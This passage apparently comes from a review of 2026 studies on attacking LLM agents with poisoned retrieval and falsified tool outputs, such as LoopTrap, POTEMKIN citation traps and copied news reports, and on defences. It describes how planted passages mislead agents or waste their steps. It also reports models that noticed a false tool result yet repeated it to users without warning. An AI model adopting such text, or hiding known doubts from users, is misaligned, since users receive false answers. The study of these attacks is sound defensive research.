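Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTrap*, studied how such text can make an agent judge a finished task to be unfinished. They wrote ten types of misleading text, which fall into four broad groups: false reports of progress, appeals to biases such as deference to authority, claims that make the task look larger or circular, and praise or scores that encourage further work. They tested eight models on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps and tools to answer. They ran each combination five times and calculated

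step increase = steps with the misleading text ÷ steps without it

The average was 2.33, so a six-step task would take about 14 steps. Xu and colleagues also grouped the types of text by the tendency each exploits. The table gives separate averages, calculated from the published results, for the four types that exploit a model's tendency to check or improve its work and for the other six.

| Model | All ten types | Appeals to check or improve | Other types |
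|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.49 |
| Grok 4 | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 2.96 | 3.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 2.56 | 1.54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73 | 2.05 | 1.52 |
| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.33 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models that produce thorough answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are especially susceptible to appeals for more checking. This is clearly true of Claude, whose step increase averaged 2.56-fold with such appeals and 1.54-fold with the other types, but not of DeepSeek-R1, whose two averages are the same. Kimi K2 Thinking was vulnerable to a different type, text that appeared to come from an authority, which raised its steps 2.8-fold. Some other types made it finish slightly sooner than usual. The ranking of the models is less certain, because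 Xu and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the most vulnerable and Gemini 3 Pro as the least, which doesn't match their table.

Appeals to authority increased the number of steps 3.58-fold on technology questions but only 1.68-fold on mathematics. An agent that can check a calculation has a reason to stop regardless of any claims on a web page about its progress. When a program tailored the misleading text to each agent and task, the average increase rose to 3.57-fold, and the largest was 25-fold.

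The tools in these experiments were simulated, which made the runs comparable but leaves some doubt about how well the results carry over to real websites. The researchers measured steps, not accuracy, so the experiments can't show whether the extra work changed any answers. They also class the attack as prompt injection, although some of its text made false claims about the task's progress instead of giving instructions.

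They suggest two defences but tested neither. A separate program could check whether the task is complete, or the agent could give less weight to retrieved text when it judges its progress. The separate check works best when there is something definite to check, such as whether software passes its tests. A limit on the number of steps would cap the cost but cut off long tasks that need more work. Agents may also keep searching because their sources cite one another in a loop, which the POTEMKIN experiment studied too.

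### When the same refusal counts as success and as failure

Refusing to answer is sometimes the best available outcome under attack. Cui and Liu (2026) tested six models in *Needle-in-RAG* against five attacks that planted wrong answers. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini abstained on 88% to 97% of the questions and gave the planted answer on 3% to 10%. The table compares it with four of the other models on Natural Questions under a version of PoisonedRAG.

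| Model | Abstained | Gave the planted answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 93.2% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 48.6% | 47.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 80% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Gemma-7B | 0% | 95% | 5% |

gpt-5-mini would rank best by a wide margin on a test of false beliefs, which would count only the planted answers. But it might well rank worst on a test of availability, which would count the questions that a model stopped answering because of the attack. It answered at most 0.4% of the questions correctly, since any right answers must be in the final column.

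Cui and Liu don't report how often the models abstained without an attack, so it is unknown how much of this abstention the attack caused. If gpt-5-mini would have answered 90 out of 100 questions from clean passages, the user lost at least 83 answers to the attack. If it would have answered only ten, the user might have lost as few as three, and most of the abstention would have happened without the attack.

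Even with that comparison, it would be hard to say whether the model was wrong to decline. If planted texts filled all the retrieval slots, the model had no genuine evidence and declining was sensible, though the user still lost an answer that the database could have supplied. In that case the retriever is at fault, and training the model to decline less often would only produce more false answers.

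Which system is better under attack therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose right answers do no harm, and two systems each get 100 questions to answer from a poisoned database. The bold system gets 60 right and 30 wrong and refuses 10, while the cautious one gets 35 right and 5 wrong and refuses 60.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of a refusal | Bold system | Cautious system | Better |
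|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 5 | Cautious |
| 5 | 1 | 160 | 85 | Cautious |
| 2 | 1 | 70 | 70 | Equal |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 65 | Bold |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 60 | Bold |

The top row corresponds to a test of false beliefs and the bottom row to a test of availability. The ranking of the two systems reverses when a wrong answer is twice as bad as a refusal. A wrong answer about a medicine's dose is probably far worse than that, so the cautious system is better for such questions. The bold system may be better for restaurant recommendations.

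Operators who make an agent more cautious also make it easier to jam. Under Chow's rule, the agent should answer only above 80% confidence if a wrong answer is five times as bad as a refusal, and only above 95% if it is 20 times as bad. Suppose genuine passages have made the agent 97% sure of a right answer, and an attacker adds reports that contradict it. If the agent treats each report as an independent source that is right 65% of the time, each one divides the odds it gives that answer by about 1.86. The attacker then needs four reports to push the agent's confidence below 80%, but only one to push it below 95%. Lenders that halt whenever their price sources disagree have the same weakness.

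### Telling induced doubt from warranted doubt

Li and colleagues added a second check to test whether GPT-5.2's refusals were justified, but it made almost no difference. The share of blocked questions fell from 76.3% to 75.9% on Natural Questions, from 68.5% to 66.0% on MS-MARCO and from 94.5% to 93.8% on HotpotQA. The planted document had supplied a plausible reason to refuse, and that reason still looked plausible on the second check. A classifier trained to detect fake news reduced the share to 53.7% on Natural Questions but barely helped on MS-MARCO.

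An operator could also watch for a sudden rise in refusals, which might reveal a broad attack. But the blockers that Shafran and colleagues made never appeared in the results for any question except their target, and one blocked question among thousands would hardly change the overall refusal rate. Users may not report it either, since they are likely to assume that the database lacks the answer, as Zhang and colleagues point out about hedged replies.

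There is much less evidence on induced doubt than on overconfidence. Several overconfidence studies measured a model's confidence with and without false documents and compared it with accuracy. The studies of blockers mostly count refusals or unhelpful replies, and LoopTrap counts steps. Neither the blocker studies nor LoopTrap reports how far a planted document lowered the model's confidence in a right answer, or whether an honest disagreement between sources would have lowered it just as much. A fair test would include both kinds of conflict, to show whether a system can discount planted contradictions and still become less confident when sources really disagree.

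One promising approach is to remove passages one at a time and rerun the model. Cui and Liu use a version of this to trace false answers to the text that caused them. They count unsupported refusals among the errors worth investigating. But by default their method starts from an answer that also appears in a retrieved passage, and a refusal usually contains no such answer.

An operator could adapt the idea by removing a passage and checking whether the model then answers. Suppose an agent can't decide whether a railway bridge opened in 1887 or 1878, but confidently answers 1887 when the operator removes one page. That page caused the doubt, but it could be a forgery or the only page whose author had checked the railway company's records. The operator would still have to find out where the page got its date.

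## POTEMKIN: an experiment with falsified tool outputs

Most of the experiments so far tested whether agents believe false answers or whether they waste effort, but not both. Zhan and colleagues tested both on the same five agents, using a system they call POTEMKIN. In about 11,000 runs, they falsified search results to see whether the agents would believe them, and added invented papers to a citation database to see whether the agents would waste time on them.

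### Between the agent and its tools

POTEMKIN is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent runs a search, POTEMKIN alters some of the results before passing them on. The agent has no other source to check the results against. The tools return saved data instead of live web pages, so the underlying material doesn't change between runs. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024, and could make up to ten tool calls per task. Google's Gemini 2.5 models wrote the false material, so no agent read text written by its own model.

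The test of belief used 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims for fact-checking. An agent searched for evidence, received ten passages and then judged the claim true or false or abstained. One, three or five of the ten passages were false. The researchers measured

drift rate = wrong verdicts ÷ (all responses − abstentions)

The paper describes the drift rate as a measure of confident wrong verdicts, but the formula ignores the agent's stated confidence. A wrong verdict with medium confidence counts as much as one with high confidence. The rate can also rise without any new errors. If an agent gets 80 claims right and 20 wrong, its drift rate is 20%. If an attack makes it abstain on 40 of the claims it had right, the rate rises to 33%.

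Abstentions probably had little effect on the results, though. All seven of GPT-4o's published rates match whole numbers of errors out of 150, which suggests the model gave a verdict on nearly every claim, even when half of the passages were false.

### The first false passage does most of the damage

The table gives the drift rates.

| Agent | No attack | 1 of 10 false | 3 of 10 false | 5 of 10 false |
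|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| Overall | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

The first false passage raised the overall rate by 32 percentage points, the next two by 16 and the last two by 2. The overall rate levelled off partly because it is an average, and DeepSeek-V3's rate kept climbing while Claude's fell.

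If each false passage independently had the same chance of changing a correct verdict, about 75% of correct verdicts would have changed with three false passages and 89% with five. The actual rates were much lower, so verdicts on some claims must have been harder to change than verdicts on others. An agent may have remembered the truth about some of these claims, or the false passages about them may have been implausible. Zhan and colleagues did not test these explanations.

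Most of the increase in errors appeared with just one false passage out of ten, so the agents weren't simply following the majority. If they had been, their error rate would have stayed close to normal with one or three false passages and risen only at five, when false and genuine passages were equal in number.

This doesn't prove that counting would have worked better. If only two of the nine genuine passages settle the claim, the vote is two to one against a single false passage, and three false passages would outvote them. An operator would therefore have to count only the passages that support or contradict the claim, which requires the agent to correctly judge which passages are relevant.

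The order of the results may matter too. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) used four artificial internets with 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, so that models could not answer from memory. Shah and Ozgur put one false article at the top of an agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could search without limit and several genuine articles supported the right answer. It made 6.6 tool calls on average, compared with 6.5 without the false article, and its stated confidence remained high. In a small trial with the same search tool, people scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

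Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents treat a high rank as a sign of reliability. But they tested only the top position, so the article might have done as much harm further down the list.

### Neutral news style persuades most

Zhan and colleagues also had Gemini write the false passages in three styles. Passages in the plain style of a news agency produced a drift rate of 54.8%, compared with 42.4% for a scholarly style with citations and statistics and 36.9% for vague, informal rumour. The news style was the most effective against all five agents. In one example, GPT-4o read a neutral but false summary of New Zealand's abortion law and confidently judged a false claim about the law to be true.

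The researchers suggest that training has made models wary of openly persuasive text. The styles may also have differed in other ways, such as how directly the passages addressed the claim. Even the rumours led to more than four times as many errors as no attack, so an agent that distrusted only badly sourced text would still be vulnerable.

### Cautious and firm wording

A separate experiment tested whether cautious wording makes agents reject true claims. The researchers wrote each claim in two versions of nearly equal length, one with a cautious phrase such as "results suggest" and one with a firm phrase such as "results prove". The table shows how often each agent's verdict was wrong.

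| Agent | True, cautious | True, firm | False, cautious | False, firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.3% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3% | 14.3% | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 26.7% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 7.1% | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.7% | 6.7% | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Overall | 14.5% | 6.8% | 43.1% | 45.7% |

Overall, the agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious, while wording made little difference for false claims. Zhan and colleagues call this pattern the "Punishment of Honesty" and warn that an attacker could suppress a true claim by restating it cautiously.

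The evidence for this is weak. The paper doesn't report how many claims each percentage is based on, but the figures fit groups of only 10 to 15. For example, 26.7% is 4 out of 15 and 6.7% is 1 out of 15. The overall figures for true claims fit 10 errors in 69 verdicts with cautious wording and 5 in 73 with firm wording, so the main result depends on five extra errors.

A standard test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.14, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven even if wording had no effect. The test treats the verdicts as independent, but they aren't, because the agents judged versions of the same claims. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares the two versions of each claim and can be more sensitive, but they don't report its p-value. If the true error rates are 14.5% and 6.8%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about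 250 independent verdicts per wording.

The effect also varied between agents. On true claims, GPT-4o and Claude showed no difference, and Qwen2.5 made slightly more errors with firm wording. The whole effect came from Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, which each made four errors with cautious wording and one with firm wording. DeepSeek-V3 was also better at spotting false claims when the wording was cautious, by the same 20 percentage points. It seems to have become less likely to call any cautiously worded claim true, whether the claim was true or false.

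Giving hedged text less weight is reasonable when its writers hedged because they were unsure, but it becomes a weakness when someone else adds the hedges. The experiment on style, which used many more claims, gives some evidence that hedging makes text less persuasive, since the hedged rumours misled the agents least. But those passages were also vague and informal, so the hedging may not be the reason.

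### Invented papers that cite one another

In the navigation test, an agent had to review research, such as the most influential papers on a method for training neural networks. It could search for papers, open one and look up its references. The researchers added invented papers to a database of 9,878 real ones from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. The invented papers cited other invented papers, in chains that eventually led back to the start. Here the citations themselves misled the agents, whereas LoopTrap used text about their progress to keep them working.

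Zhan and colleagues counted an agent as trapped if it visited at least one invented paper. They then measured

wasted share = visits to invented papers ÷ visits to all papers

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 entered the trap in about 95% of runs, and both cited invented papers in their reviews. Among agents that entered, the average wasted share ranged from 45% for GPT-4o to 73% for DeepSeek-V3, excluding Llama-3, which rarely entered. Invented papers trapped agents in 55.4% of runs when they supposedly came from prestigious journals or conferences, and in 26.4% when they had obvious flaws such as a made-up venue. GPT-4o still entered 52.4% of the obvious traps.

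The paper's detailed results show very little looping, although its summary describes agents collapsing into "infinite loops". An agent returned to invented papers at least twice in only 0.9% of runs. Trapped agents looked up fewer than four papers or reference lists on average, so many would have stopped before completing a loop of five papers. This may be why the length of the loop made almost no difference. The main harm was that agents spent about half of a short search on worthless papers and sometimes cited them.

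### An agent that doesn't look can't get trapped

Llama-3 entered the trap in only 5.6% of runs, which made it seem the safest agent, but it hardly used its tools. It called none in 43% of runs and only searched in another 49%. Zhan and colleagues therefore also report separate results for runs in which an agent opened at least one paper and looked up at least one set of references.

| Agent | Trapped, all runs | Runs with both steps | Trapped, among those |
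|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 201 of 448 | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 110 of 447 | 50.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.6% | 8 of 450 | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 245 of 441 | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 297 of 443 | 95.6% |

Llama-3 took both steps in just eight runs and got trapped in seven of them. Eight runs are too few for a precise estimate (the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%), but they give no reason to think Llama-3 would be safe if it used its tools more often. The researchers sensibly recommend treating an agent that seldom uses its tools as untested.

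The last column is also biased, because it includes only runs in which agents explored further, and those agents had more chances to come across an invented paper. It omits about half of the runs in which Claude got trapped, because opening a single invented paper counts as entering the trap even if the agent never looks up any references. Readers need both rates and the number of runs in which the agent used its tools.

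The researchers also tried Llama-3 with Reflexion, a method in which an agent reviews its own attempts. With Reflexion, Llama-3 took both steps in 11.4% of runs, up from 1.8%, and the trap rate among those runs was 68.6%, down from 87.5%. The researchers see this as an improvement in robustness, but the 87.5% figure comes from the same eight runs.

### Are the two weaknesses independent?

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false claims and avoiding traps are separate abilities, and report that agents that are good at one tend to be bad at the other. To check that their results weren't limited to older models, they repeated the main tests on five newer ones, with up to 100 tasks per model in each test. The table compares the two groups of models. Its results for the test of belief are from the condition where five of ten passages were false.

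| Older model | Drift rate | Trapped | Newer model | Drift rate | Trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% | GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% | Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% | Kimi-K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |

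These figures don't show an inverse pattern. Among the older agents, Claude and Llama-3 had the two lowest rates on both tests, and Qwen2.5 had the highest on both. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is 0.8 for the older agents and 0.5 for the newer ones. With only five agents in each group, either correlation could easily be due to chance, but neither supports the idea that agents more resistant to one attack are less resistant to the other.

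The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which belief attacks would succeed, then used it to predict which traps would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.55, little better than chance. A classifier trained on traps and tested on belief attacks scored 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.62), which is slightly but measurably better than chance. These results suggest that the features that make a false passage persuasive mostly differ from those that make a trap work. They don't show whether agents that resist one attack also tend to resist the other.

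The results provide good support for the narrower conclusion that a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest drift rate of all ten models but still entered 58% of the traps, more than twice as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Operators should therefore run both tests.

### Newer models still adopt false results

All four companies with models in both groups reduced their drift rates, and the average fell from 58.4% to 42.5%. The average trap rate among the newer models was 72.7%, the same as among the older models when Llama-3 is excluded.

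Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested even newer models on 90 factual questions. They rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer and removed the right one. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 gave the false answer in 49% to 59% of the runs in which they saw it. Some errors are hard to avoid when the results don't contain the right answer, but the models also switched to the false answer 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

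In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of doubt in 14 other models. Two Qwen models that write out their reasoning noted a problem in 88% to 96% of the cases in which they went on to repeat a false result from a code interpreter, and they often wrote down the right number too. But across all 14 models and both tools, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result warned the user.

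### Defences that also reject good evidence

Zhan and colleagues tried two simple defences. One filtered out text with high perplexity. The other, called spotlighting, was a prompt telling the agent to scrutinise what its tools returned. The last column shows how many tasks the agents completed when nothing had been falsified.

| Defence | Belief attacks that succeeded | Traps that succeeded | Honest tasks completed |
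|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 48.5% | 83% |
| Perplexity filter | 22% | 0% | 48% |
| Spotlighting | 14% | 0% | 54% |
| Both | 16% | 0% | 58% |

Both defences stopped every trap, but they also created false uncertainty of their own. At its default setting, the perplexity filter flagged all genuine material, so its success against traps means little. A looser setting still wrongly flagged 70% of genuine material. Spotlighting did better, but agents that used it had a completion rate on honest tasks 29 percentage points lower.

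Milder instructions did less harm to accuracy on genuine results but were also less effective against false ones. When Yang and colleagues told six models to check suspicious results with further tool calls, the share of false search results that the models adopted fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, with no loss of accuracy on genuine results. Telling the models to compare results with what they already knew reduced adoption to 67.6%, but also reduced accuracy on genuine results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Labelling the false results as having low reliability reduced adoption to 70.3%.

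Further checks help only if they use information the attacker doesn't control. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), false tool outputs reduced a data-analysis agent's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. Running the tool again helped when only one output was false. When the tool kept returning false outputs, the agent sometimes gave a wrong answer even after checking.

An independent checker may work much better. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 to look up an item's colour code. When a tool record gave a false code and the model had no way to check it, the model adopted the code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. Marking the record as unchecked didn't help, since the model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials. In a separate run, the model could also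 call a tool that always returned the right code. It called the tool every time and adopted none of the 96 false codes. The instructions also differed in that run, so the checker may not account for the whole difference. An agent on the open web also rarely has a source that is always right.

Zhan and colleagues propose deeper changes but have not tested them. An agent could compare sources and trace where each one got its information, or developers could reward appropriate scepticism during training. A system could also use one component to gather evidence and another to judge whether to accept it, and act only on evidence the second has checked.

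## Copied reports counted as separate confirmations

Comparing sources, as Zhan and colleagues propose, helps only if the sources are independent. Suppose three local newspapers date a railway bridge to 1878, but two of them copied the third. An agent that counts them as three confirmations will be too sure of the date. Someone who plants a false report may not have to write the copies, since news sites reprint one another every day and blogs repeated the hot-dog claim after the BBC hoax.

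### How much news is copied

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies. They cut the opening of each article into overlapping runs of five words and compared articles from different outlets:

similarity = runs that appear in both articles ÷ runs that appear in at least one of them

They treated two articles as copies if their similarity was about 0.6 or more, and joined linked articles into chains. By this measure, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the 12,243 chains involved only two outlets, but 165 involved more than ten. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and the rest must have contained copies of many sampled articles.

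The researchers then classified 150 of the linked pairs. In 52 pairs, both outlets had run the same news-agency story, and in 40, both had the same owner. Another 31 pairs came from syndication, press releases or republished articles. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages. Removing that text made the detector more accurate but did not change the 18.9% figure.

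This copying need not be deceptive, since newspapers pay news agencies for the right to reprint their stories. But a search may return articles from five newspapers that all depend on one reporter.

### Three reprints of a lie

Metales and colleagues next tested whether language models treat copied reports as separate confirmations. They asked four models to judge claims about invented people, such as which city someone was born in. Because the people were invented, the models had almost no evidence except the reports they were given. These were one sentence long and carried the names of invented outlets. The table shows how many times out of 80 each model accepted a false claim.

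| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 100% |

Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. When given three identical reports instead of one, Llama 3.2 accepted 52 claims it had rejected and rejected none it had accepted. The result for phi4 was similar. Both are small models, with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could hardly increase the number.

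For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, but the models had to answer true or false, which hid much of the effect. When they could also answer "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the false claims after one report and 59% after three copies. It mostly answered "unsure" after one report, as it should have, but after the copies it often accepted the claim instead. The same happened with phi4, whose acceptance rose from 33% to 96%.

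The models accepted true claims about invented people about as often as false ones, which is unsurprising because nothing in the reports distinguished the two. So a high acceptance rate isn't necessarily a mistake. If nine out of ten single reports in a news feed are true, a model that believes them all will usually be right. The jump in acceptance from one report to three copies is harder to defend, because a reprint adds little or no new information.

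Copies had a smaller effect when a claim concerned something the models already knew about. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of such false claims from 7% to 24%, and its acceptance of genuine updates to old facts from 5% to 20%. Its prior knowledge therefore made it less likely to accept true updates as well as false claims.

Ten copies persuaded the two small models less often than three copies did. The length of the text doesn't explain this for phi4, which still accepted 93% of the claims when the researchers mixed three copies with seven reports on other subjects. Some of phi4's answers hit the length limit before reaching a verdict, but excluding them raises its acceptance rate for ten copies only from 50% to 61%. The models may treat ten identical reports as suspect, though the experiment can't confirm that. Ten copies were still far more persuasive than one report.

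### Outlet names and notes about origin

The researchers also varied what the models could see about where three identical reports came from.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| One outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three outlets and a note that they shared one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
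| Three outlets and a table tracing them to one agency story | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three outlets and a false note that they were independent | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |

Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the number of outlet names, because three copies from one outlet had no more effect on it than a single report. Both repetition and the number of outlets influenced phi4. When identical text appeared under the well-known names of Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC, phi4's acceptance fell to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 50%, perhaps because rival organisations rarely publish the same sentence.

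A model that reasoned well from the note about a shared source would treat the three copies as one report, so its acceptance rate should fall to roughly the rate for a single report, which was 6% for Llama 3.2, 21% for phi4 and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The note barely changed the small models' acceptance rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and accepted no claims, not even the true ones. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources.

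The results with the "unsure" option make that reaction look more reasonable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsure about 89% of the claims after a single report, and about all of them after three copies with the note. Its confidence may have fallen only a little, but enough to turn a weak yes into a weak no when it couldn't answer "unsure".

Falsely describing the copies as independent didn't make Gemini 2.5 Pro more trusting. But when the researchers falsely labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, its acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. An attacker who can add such labels could therefore make a model doubt true news.

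In these tests, the models were told where reports came from, so the results don't show whether a model can work that out for itself, for instance from an agency credit or a shared mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim that came in three different wordings, although different wording doesn't make reports independent. But in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), two other models gave a copy and a paraphrase almost exactly the same weight.

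### One report per chain

If a note doesn't reliably help, an operator can remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulated news feed, where one model judged each claim and a smaller model learned from the claims the first model accepted. Each false claim appeared in an original report and ten exact copies. Half of the true claims each came from a single chain of reports, and the rest each came from two or three independent chains. The judging model saw either all the reports, up to ten at a time, or only the earliest report from each chain that a copy detector had found.

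| Judge | False claims accepted, all reports | False claims accepted, one per chain | True claims accepted, all reports | True claims accepted, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

All four judges accepted fewer false claims, and their acceptance rate for true claims fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least because one report was usually enough for it to accept a claim.

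The gains were limited partly because the simulated detector found only 92% of the copies. The chance that it missed at least one of ten is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

so the judge often saw two or more reports that looked separate. The same figure explains why a simple counting rule did badly. A rule that accepted any claim with two separate chains let through 57% of the false claims, and it rejected half of the true ones because they had only one chain. Requiring three reports of any kind was worse still, since it admitted every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims.

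Removing copies also didn't make Llama 3.2 a reliable judge of claims. About 25% of the claims in the feed were false. Among the claims Llama 3.2 accepted, 41% were false when it saw all the reports and 33% when it saw one per chain, so accepting every claim would have resulted in a smaller share of false ones. For phi4, the share of accepted claims that were false fell from 28% to 19%.

In a second test, the researchers inserted the claims into real news articles and ran their detectors on them. Acceptance of copied lies fell from 57% to 9% for phi4 and from 56% to 7% for Llama 3.2. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. These results probably overstate the benefit, because the articles that carried the lies came from chains that the same detector had already found. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell so much because repetition had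 led it to accept those too. Although that was a bad reason to accept them, the user still loses true information when the model stops accepting them.

Detectors that look for similar text miss reworded copies, and separate sources that agree to spread the same lie remain an unsolved problem.

Any such system also has to group the reports correctly. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence either as one record or as four. When the words came from one source, splitting them into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. When they came from four sources, merging them into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. Wrongly merging independent sources can distort a model's judgement about as much as splitting a single source.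 Many RAG systems split long pages into chunks, so they may give a long page extra weight even without any attempt at deception.

### Papers from the same trial

Reports with different wording can still come from the same source. For example, a clinical trial often leads to a main report and later papers on side effects or particular groups of patients. The later papers can add useful detail, but they are based on the same trial.

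Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models respect this distinction. One case concerned the claim that the drug erenumab makes migraines less frequent. The researchers started with the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then used two more papers: a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial, ARISE.

They first asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 which of the two papers came from an independent trial. It answered correctly in all ten calls for each of three cases like this one. In separate calls, they gave it the starting evidence and the second paper from the same trial, and asked for an overall assessment. It marked that paper as independent confirmation in all 15 calls. But when evidence was repeated exactly or left unchanged, it handled it correctly in all 45 calls across nine cases.

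Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, showed the same gap in some cases. Two others couldn't reliably identify the independent trial.

Krishna and colleagues then labelled the papers by trial and told the models to combine the evidence from each trial. In two further cases, this reduced GPT-5.5's error rate from four out of five calls to none, and the model still gave credit to papers from separate trials. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B kept making the error every time. The note about copied news had also helped one model and not another.

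The study is small. The 15 calls repeat only three cases, and many answers from the smaller models were unusable because they broke the required format. The researchers counted how often a model labelled a paper as independent, but they did not measure how much the paper raised the model's confidence in the drug. GPT-5.5 did not see its earlier answer when it made the overall assessment, so a reminder might have been enough, but the researchers did not test that. The results do show that an operator who asks a model whether two papers share a trial can't assume it will use the answer later.

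Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap in logic puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. They asked twelve models to check wrong solutions, then offered the same solutions as suggestions when the models tried to solve the puzzles. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had identified as invalid. Many could rarely solve the puzzles alone, so they had no better answer to give, but they could have declined to use the suggested one.

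### Why studies of repetition disagree

In another experiment by Kawada and Kellis, exact repetition had little effect. They gave nine models an arithmetic problem and up to eight copies of a tool message with a wrong answer, and measured how far the messages shifted the log odds of the wrong answer against the right one. Depending on the model, the shift from eight copies was between 18% smaller and 27% larger than the shift from one. It would have been eight times as large if a model had treated the copies as independent and equally strong evidence. A second message that wasn't an exact copy did add to the shift, but less than the first message had.

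This seems to conflict with the results for Llama 3.2 and phi4 in the news experiment. However, all the repeats came from one tool, and Llama 3.2 also ignored repetition when the copies came from one outlet. The tasks differed too, since a model can work out some arithmetic for itself but not where an invented person was born. Differences between the models probably also account for part of the conflict, because phi4 responded to repetition even from a single outlet.

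*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found an even stronger effect of repetition on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Naphade gave each model up to ten passages that contradicted its first answer, either different passages from the web or paraphrases of a single one. The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

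| Model | Different passages | Paraphrases of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.7% | 75.6% |
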